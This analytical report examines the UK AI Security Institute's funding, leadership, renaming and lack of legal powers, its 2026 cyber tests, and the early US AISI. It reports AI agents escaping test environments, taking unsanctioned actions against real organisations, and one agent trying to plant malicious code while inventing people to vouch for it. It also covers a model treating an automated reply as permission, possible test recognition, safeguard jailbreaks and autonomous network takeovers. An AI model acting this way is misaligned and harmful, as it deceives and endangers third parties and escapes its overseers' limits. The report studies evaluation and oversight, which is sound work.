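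10 Downing Street's later *We need to draw a line in the sand* refers to another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, "on top of £200m at the last Spending Review". The £200 million is hard to reconcile with the institute's £240 million from the same review, so the departmental table is a better guide to what the institute was promised.

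The institute will have to work out how its own research on agents fits with the new unit. The biosecurity laboratory creates a possible conflict of interest for the government, because OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government will therefore depend on two of the companies it tests for help with another security programme, and ministers may be slower to criticise them. The credits do not give either company any control over the institute's tests.

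### Staff and leadership

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, claimed that the UK had built the largest government team in the world for understanding AI's capabilities and risks. He did not say how many people were on it. The institute's budget is only a loose guide to its staff numbers, because it also has to pay for the large amount of computing needed to test agents.

Hogarth was still the institute's chair in February 2025. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led much of the technical work, and in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says that she would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and divide her time between Downing Street and the institute. The arrangement gave the institute direct access to ministers but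 left Leung less time for her work there.

It also made that access depend on one person. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government had not chosen a new AI adviser when it announced the change. The institute lost its full-time technical head during a difficult autumn but kept some of her advice.

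Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors at the end of November.

The institute seems to have kept its direct line to the Prime Minister after Leung's move. Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July, quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and asked the institute to publish it. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. This is good evidence that the institute's views were reaching the top of government, but it does not show how well its more routine findings reached the officials who could use them.

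Leadership changes reveal little about turnover among the researchers who run the tests. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising eight openings, at least four of which were general invitations to express interest. This suggests it was still recruiting, but the list doesn't show whether new staff were expanding a team or replacing people who had left. Turnover would matter a good deal because much of the skill in elicitation and reading transcripts comes from practice.

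### The change of name in 2025

Kyle renamed the institute in a speech in Munich on 14 February 2025, and its remit changed in some ways too. DSIT announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its 2023 remit had included both bias and misinformation.

The main addition was a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation on how far models could help with dangerous science. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open-weight ones. In his speech he mentioned DeepSeek, which had just surprised the industry.

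Kyle argued for the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, partly on the grounds that the institute's staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as bias or policing speech. He also thought the new name was closer to what the public would expect such a body to do, and that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it.

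Some critics thought the change narrowed the institute's mandate. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a jibe from the technology site The Register that people could now enjoy biased, racist AI so long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes. It also reports complaints on the institute's own LinkedIn page that safety covers more than security does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, was worried about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence. *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treats the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the group thinks the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security.

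Kyle's argument is fairly strong on freedom of speech. A government body that ruled on which political statements a model should make would soon make political enemies, and its findings on biological weapons might lose credibility. His argument is weaker on bias, because testers can measure bias without settling any large political question, as NIST does with facial recognition.

The government replied that others would do this work. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination. But supporting new remedies is different from testing an unreleased frontier model for bias, which requires the kind of access the institute had. This part of the narrowing therefore looks real, though how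 much it matters depends on how much the institute had been doing about bias before, and the institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start.

The institute's remit still included the risk that people will lose control of AI, even though its new name dropped the word "safety". Kyle said in the Munich speech that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and his list of the institute's tasks included research on how AI could undermine human control. In the press release, he said the institute's work "won't change".

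Ministers have an obvious reason to stress continuity when they rename something, but what the institute did later mostly supports him:

- In October 2025 Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written answer to a question in the Lords, listed risks from autonomous systems alongside cyber attacks, chemical and biological dangers, and criminal misuse.
- In December 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan described the institute's role as building evidence on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
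- The openings in October 2026 included posts on alignment and on human influence.
- The AI Security Institute's website was featuring a large study of how AI models persuade people, which overlaps with the old concern about misinformation.

The institute's letter to Burnham in November 2026 is the clearest evidence that it was still concerned with safety, as well as security in the narrow sense. In the letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could exceed people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

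The name therefore changed more than the research did, but the new emphasis may still affect what the public learns. Kyle said the government could not publicly discuss the results of its tests on other countries' models and would share them with allies. Some secrecy is hard to avoid when a test shows how to get dangerous help out of a model. But businesses cannot use secret results to choose a model, and outside researchers cannot check them.

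### Testing without legal powers

The institute is a directorate of a government department and has no statute of its own, which leaves it exposed in two ways that would need different remedies.

Kyle was able to rename the institute and change its remit in a speech, and a later minister could presumably merge or close it without Parliament having to repeal a law. By late 2026 it was also unclear which department the institute belonged to. A parliamentary letter that September listed Narayan's departments as the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but the institute's website still placed it within DSIT at the end of November.

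Parliament also has limited means of supervising the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee of MPs had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. These are small problems and may only have been poor administration. But a law setting up the institute could require it to report to Parliament regularly, which would make MPs less dependent on its availability.

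The second weakness is that companies can withhold their models from the institute. On the day of the renaming, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would continue to work closely with the institute. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. When asked about this in the Commons, Burnham spoke about AI's risks and its uses in keeping people safe. A government spokesperson said that the institute was still collaborating with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release. Neither of them denied the report in the replies LBC quotes. If the report was right, the government could not use a voluntary agreement to force Anthropic to share the model.

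*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard definition of accountability with three conditions: someone outside an organisation can see what it does, can require it to justify itself, and can impose consequences if the answer is poor. UK AISI can help with the first when a company cooperates. It has no power to require a justification or impose consequences, although ministers can apply pressure by speaking publicly or to the companies' heads.

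Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but the government's answers on this grew vaguer during 2025. In March a minister, Clark, replied to a question about giving the institute regulatory powers by saying that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In July she answered a similar question about statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lloyd made the same point in October. This approach is reasonable for an AI system in a hospital or a bank, but it does little for testers who need to see a model before anyone uses it.

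There was still no bill in December 2025, when LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for a law against the pursuit of superintelligence, with the institute as the likely regulator. The argument for using the institute is that it already has expertise a new regulator would take years to build, but companies may cooperate less with a body that can punish them. Kyle's promise in Munich that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access" is probably part of why companies let the institute test their models.

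A more modest law could require companies to provide their models for testing without letting the institute block a release. This would directly address the problem reported in September. It would not guarantee good tests, because testers also need technical help from the company's staff, which is hard to compel. Most leading developers are also American, and one that disliked the requirement might delay its British release. Still, a government that intends to rely on these tests should want some recourse when a company refuses to provide its model.

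In late 2026 *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. In his November statement Burnham continued to rely on persuasion. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also planned to use Britain's 2027 leadership of the G20 group of large economies to seek international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The law he promised to pass was a cyber security bill covering essential services, data centres and IT providers.

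### Why the institute kept its funding

A Conservative government founded the institute, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it, although new governments often close their predecessors' projects. Kyle had replaced the Conservative Michelle Donelan as Technology Secretary by the time the institute was renamed, and Kendall held the post by April 2026, when she gave the speech *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (Kendall 2026).

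The institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of DSIT's planned research spending over the same four years, so closing it would have saved little. The long settlement also protected it when Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, because its budget already ran to 2030 and would continue unless he decided to cut it.

Its lack of power probably helped as well, because companies have little reason to campaign against an institute that cannot block their products. The industry has lobbied for it instead. Before the October Budget, techUK asked for more money for the institute and called it one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally. Ministers value that standing too, and in September 2026 the government was describing the institute as the best funded of its kind in the world.

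Ministers with very different views of the risk could also justify the institute in terms that suited their own politics. Sunak presented it as part of British leadership on AI safety. Kyle, who said that the UK rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", presented it as a way to protect citizens from crime and hostile states, and to give businesses the confidence to use AI. Burnham has used it to support his warning that people could lose control of AI. That all three found a use for it fits the argument that such expertise is worth having at many levels of risk, although politicians also keep institutions for less admirable reasons, such as not wanting to look careless.

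The institute survived up to 2025 without strong support. That year's settlement planned for a slightly smaller budget while models were improving quickly. The large increase came only after a series of alarming events. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that before October's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing, and that two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

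When the alarm came, the government could fund a team that already had three years of experience and working relations with the companies, as people who favour building expertise early would hope. It is much less clear that the institute's supporters would all back giving it legal powers. The trade association that wanted it to have more money admires its expertise, and so does the LabourList contributor who wanted it to enforce a ban on superintelligence, but they would probably disagree about legal powers.

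## What the UK institute's cyber tests told the government in 2026

UK AISI had been testing models' hacking ability since 2023, so it could follow the change that alarmed ministers in 2026 as it happened. Its cyber work is therefore a good test of whether state expertise helps when a risk is rising fast. To have helped, the institute must have noticed the change and described it accurately, and somebody must have acted differently as a result.

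### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute's early cyber tests adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. The institute then moved to building its own cyber ranges because the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

One of the institute's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

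In such a long chain, a small improvement at each step makes a large difference to how often the model finishes. Suppose, to simplify, that all 32 steps are equally hard and the model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will finish about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). At 96% it will finish 27%, and at 98%, 52%. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but the calculation shows how a model can fail for a long time and then start completing whole attacks after a modest improvement.

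The institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so its score is a lower bound. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial part.

The Last Ones was also easier than many real networks. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and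 promised to build harder ranges with active monitoring and response.

In May the institute reported on a later saved version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the Cooling Tower range, which it did in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 in 10.

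Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. The two versions of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in nine of their twenty combined attempts. If they were equally good, their totals would still differ by three or more about 37% of the time by chance. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

These tests also helped settle an argument about whether Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. UK AISI's results support part of this. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, so Anthropic's model was not uniquely capable. But two companies had made large advances at about the same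 time. GPT-5.4 had scored only 52.4%, and before April 2025 no model could complete expert-level tasks at all.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute could make like-for-like comparisons because it had run the same kinds of test since 2023. A government without testers could have read Anthropic's announcement and its critics but would have had little basis for deciding which was right.

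### How quickly the models were improving

UK AISI measured the speed of progress with its 80% time horizon, which is how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The testers work out the horizon from a model's successes and failures, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. They then fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to find how long the horizon takes to double.

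In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the November rate and 5.9 at the February rate.

The difference matters to anyone planning defences. Models would go from handling one-hour tasks to handling eight-hour tasks in two years at the slower rate, and in about 14 months at the faster one. A department that had planned a two-year programme to replace its old computers would then have about ten months less than it thought.

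Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either curve implied. The institute had six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Because the two models passed nearly everything, testers could not tell how long a task would have to be before they failed, so the upper limits of both estimates were very uncertain. The institute said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

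The doubling times are uncertain. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the institute relied on estimates for the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. Still, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, and the non-profit METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The evidence that the doubling time is a matter of months is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular figure.

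### When the testing itself caused incidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cyber tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Later in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, because someone had mistakenly left a testing environment connected to the internet. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it.

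UK AISI soon had an incident of its own. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system, and they stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

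Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are poor guides to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

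The testers had created unusual conditions by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to see the most that the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route, but some agents with correct instructions behaved in the same way. The institute could not establish how far the agents believed that their targets were real.

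The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had run the agents without restricting their network access, and found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that and the missing filters. His criticism of the containment seems right. In its report, UK AISI justified the open access by saying that a capable human attacker would have the internet too, but admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Open access explains how the agents could reach real people, but it does less to explain why they tried to deceive them. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deception, and had not thought such an instruction necessary.

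Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation, a private one, disclosed similar incidents on the same day. The case for government testing still has to take accidents into account. To use invented numbers, a 1% chance each year of an accident that caused £1 billion of damage would add £10 million to an institute's expected annual cost.

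After the incident, UK AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. It also began auditing its earlier tests. In October it published an examination of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that by December the institute was running its most demanding cyber test offline and monitoring the models separately to keep them within bounds.

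### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

The institute also designed a new test based on what it had learned from such incidents. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, testers put the model in a simulation where it could attack software outside the scope of its task without touching any live system. They again switched off its cyber filters. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorized attack on the simulated software supply chain, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

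The testers then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that reply as approval, even after noting that it was probably automated.

By contrast, OpenAI had said, based on its own tests, that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation covering 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket.

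Both sets of results could be right. In OpenAI's simulation of a very large number of tasks, the model misbehaved about once in 1,600. UK AISI built a situation likely to draw out one dangerous kind of behaviour. A model can break rules less often in general and still be more likely to do something serious in particular circumstances. This is a good reason to have a second tester who chooses different circumstances, though that tester need not work for a government.

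The main limitation, as the institute acknowledged, is that the model may have recognised the simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may attack more freely because it thinks nobody can be hurt. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute judged it "possible" that GPT-6 Astra would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. This cautious conclusion seems about as much as the evidence supports.

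### A network with no planted way in

The institute published its most striking result on 1 December 2026. The Last Ones had contained a route to the goal planted by its designers. Zero Energy, a newer range that simulates a research company's network, has no planted route. The institute spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on cyber security, helped review the range's defences.

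GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated research network in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026); Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%.

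The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
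|---|---|---|
| Planted route to the goal | Yes | No |
| Defensive software | Little | Automated protection on each machine |
| People responding to the attack | None | None |
| First model to finish | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, every completed attempt |

Most of the weaknesses in this test made the attack easier. The safeguards on the models were off, as they had been in the earlier incidents. Nobody was watching the network, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well with how the range ran. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, though no login details. Unlike most organisations' networks, the range had no cloud services or real users, but it is hard to say whether that made the attack easier or harder.

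Other features of the tests probably made the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. The institute said the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it had reported. It plans to fix the starting position and to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately.

Independent evidence supports the view that the improvement was real. Irregular, the company that had worked with UK AISI on token budgets, tests models against ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on harder ones from 15% to 30%.

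All three models in the December test came from OpenAI, and the institute said only that it expected to test other companies' models in the future. The government therefore knew much less about how Anthropic's or Google's newest models would perform on the same network. This gap is a result of relying on voluntary access, which Anthropic had declined to give for its latest model in September, according to the Financial Times.

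The GPT-5.6 Sol result shows how a reassuring test can mislead. If the institute had finished Zero Energy in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest models it was testing, every attempt would presumably have failed. Officials might have concluded that a well-secured network was safe from AI, and in September OpenAI would have released a model that proved them wrong. Cooling Tower had already shown this problem on a smaller scale, when Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April and a later version succeeded by May.

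The institute's staff did not foresee this pace either. They had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare reports that they raised their forecasts throughout the year and that models still improved faster than forecast. The government gained more from the staff's ability to test each new model soon after it appeared than from their predictions.

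### What the findings changed

The October increase in the institute's budget is the hardest effect to attribute to the tests, because it followed several other alarming events as well as the institute's findings. In May the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the tests showed cyber abilities "advancing much faster than we expected", in a statement carried by longform.social. So the tests plausibly helped the case for more money, but ministers might have agreed to it without them. GCHQ is also building an AI-powered national cyber defence, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, but it has its own evidence about hackers and may well have wanted this without the tests.

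The effects on companies are a little clearer. After the July incident, the institute worked with GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, to remove what the agents had left behind. Anthropic said it would examine the transcripts of Mythos 5's behaviour. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes repairs that followed earlier government tests.

It is less certain that the institute's tests led to the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI had concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber ability, and it set out the safeguards such a model needed. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that when the December results appeared, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections. OpenAI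 would probably have added most of these protections without the institute. In August, soon after both the institute's incident and the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. The breach was the stronger reason for OpenAI to act.

The best-documented effect is on the government's advice to organisations. UK AISI said in May that it tracks the speed of progress to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the NCSC, which then advise businesses. In December the NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as the Zero Energy results. It is addressed to all organisations, including banks and the operators of critical infrastructure.

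Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and take offline old systems that they cannot maintain (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The NCSC also said that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber. Haigh repeated that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

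He also admitted that none of the advice was new. The tests had made it more urgent, which helps an organisation decide whether to replace an old system this year or in three years. Some organisations may have found a real attack more persuasive than a simulation. The week before, an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had cut off many of its online services, and millions of benefit claimants still could not use them on the fifth day.

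According to TRT Haber, the institute also shared the findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before his 30 November statement on keeping control of AI. He had the institute's letter about AI systems that improve themselves as well, so it is hard to tell how much the cyber results influenced his statement.

Defenders can also use the tests to estimate roughly how long they have before open-weight models can do the same things, when companies' safeguards will matter much less. In July the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The institute says only that this may happen in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI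 model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. An organisation that starts replacing its old systems in December 2026 may not finish in time, but it can at least decide which ones to disconnect first.

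## The US institute from its founding to its renaming, 2023 to 2025

### A new institute inside an old agency

At the end of October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department many tasks. On 1 November, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the Bletchley Park summit, the department announced that it would create US AISI inside NIST to help carry them out.

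According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. It would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give outside researchers places to test for new risks. Much of this was the kind of work NIST had always done. The UK's institute, by contrast, grew out of a team the British government had hired specifically to test frontier models.

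In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly was a White House economic adviser who had helped shape Biden's order. Tabassi was a senior NIST scientist who had led work on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI (the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The institute set up a base in the San Francisco area, near the companies whose models it hoped to test.

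The institute did not reach agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until 29 August 2024. The agreements built on voluntary safety commitments that Raimondo had helped to secure from leading AI companies in July 2023. Each company signed a memorandum that set out how the institute would get access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI and suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

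### Two joint tests with the UK

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than eight weeks after signing. The American and British institutes had already tested it, and they also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They ran separate tests and compared their findings.

Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. At each step, software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model reasoned in writing and proposed a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

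The table gives some of the scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each new model appears beside the best of the older models the testers compared it with.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best older model, November | o1 | Best older model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
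| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

Most of these differences are small. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American hacking challenges, and the best older model solved 14. With so few tasks, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the one-challenge gap is no evidence that either model was better. The o1 result is more informative because o1 solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

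The British hacking scores suggest that a model's result can depend on how testers run it. The older models in the December tests were the upgraded Claude and the three models it had been compared with in November. None of the four had scored above 36% in November, but one scored 46% in December. The models had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that the testers had found a better way to run them, although chance may have played a part.

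The biology tests showed the same problem more clearly. US AISI used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, whose creators had also recorded the scores of PhD-level experts. Without tools, Claude did much worse than the experts in every category except reading tables of data. With bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

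The institutes also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and US AISI succeeded in most cases with methods anyone could find online. This was probably the finding Anthropic could most easily use. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

US AISI had help from specialists at other federal agencies, which a private tester would have struggled to get. Those from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped test o1's hacking ability, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

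The public learned less from these tests than the companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before releasing their models, but the institutes published them four weeks after Claude's release and about two weeks after o1's. UK AISI withheld its biology results altogether. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the findings as a sign that the model was safe to release. They had tested a few abilities for a limited time, and users with more time would probably find ways to make the model perform better.

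This was still respectable output for an institute little more than a year old. It had also helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and in January 2025 NIST published a second draft of guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models.

### Why it was easy to undo

US AISI existed because of an executive order by President Biden, which a later president could revoke without Congress's approval. Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and he did so within days of returning to office in January 2025. He also ordered a review, to be finished within 180 days, of everything the government had done under Biden's order.

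This did not abolish the institute, because the Commerce Department could keep it going within NIST, but no law required the department to. Brookings described the institute as established "on a temporary basis". In 2024 Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chaired the House's task force on AI, had tried with other members to establish and fund the institute through a spending bill. In February 2025 he promised to reintroduce legislation.

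The staff were also easy to remove. Federal employees new to the career civil service serve a probationary period in which managers can dismiss them much more easily than established staff. Employees can also be put on probation after a transfer or a promotion into management. As Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional, virtually everyone at US AISI was on probation because the institute was so new.

A statute could have required the department to maintain a testing institute, but the department could still have dismissed the people who knew how to do the testing and taken a year to replace them. Any government that builds a team quickly will have this problem at first, because nearly everyone on the team will be a recent hire. People who want governments to build expertise early and fast therefore have good reason to care about employment terms as well as budgets.

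### The cuts that were forecast and the cuts that happened

On the first day of the new administration, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets personnel policy for the federal government, sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider dismissing probationary employees. US AISI could have lost almost all of its staff as a result.

The institute first lost its director, Kelly, who announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving on 5 February, a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025)). The government also left the institute's staff out of that month's AI summit in Paris.

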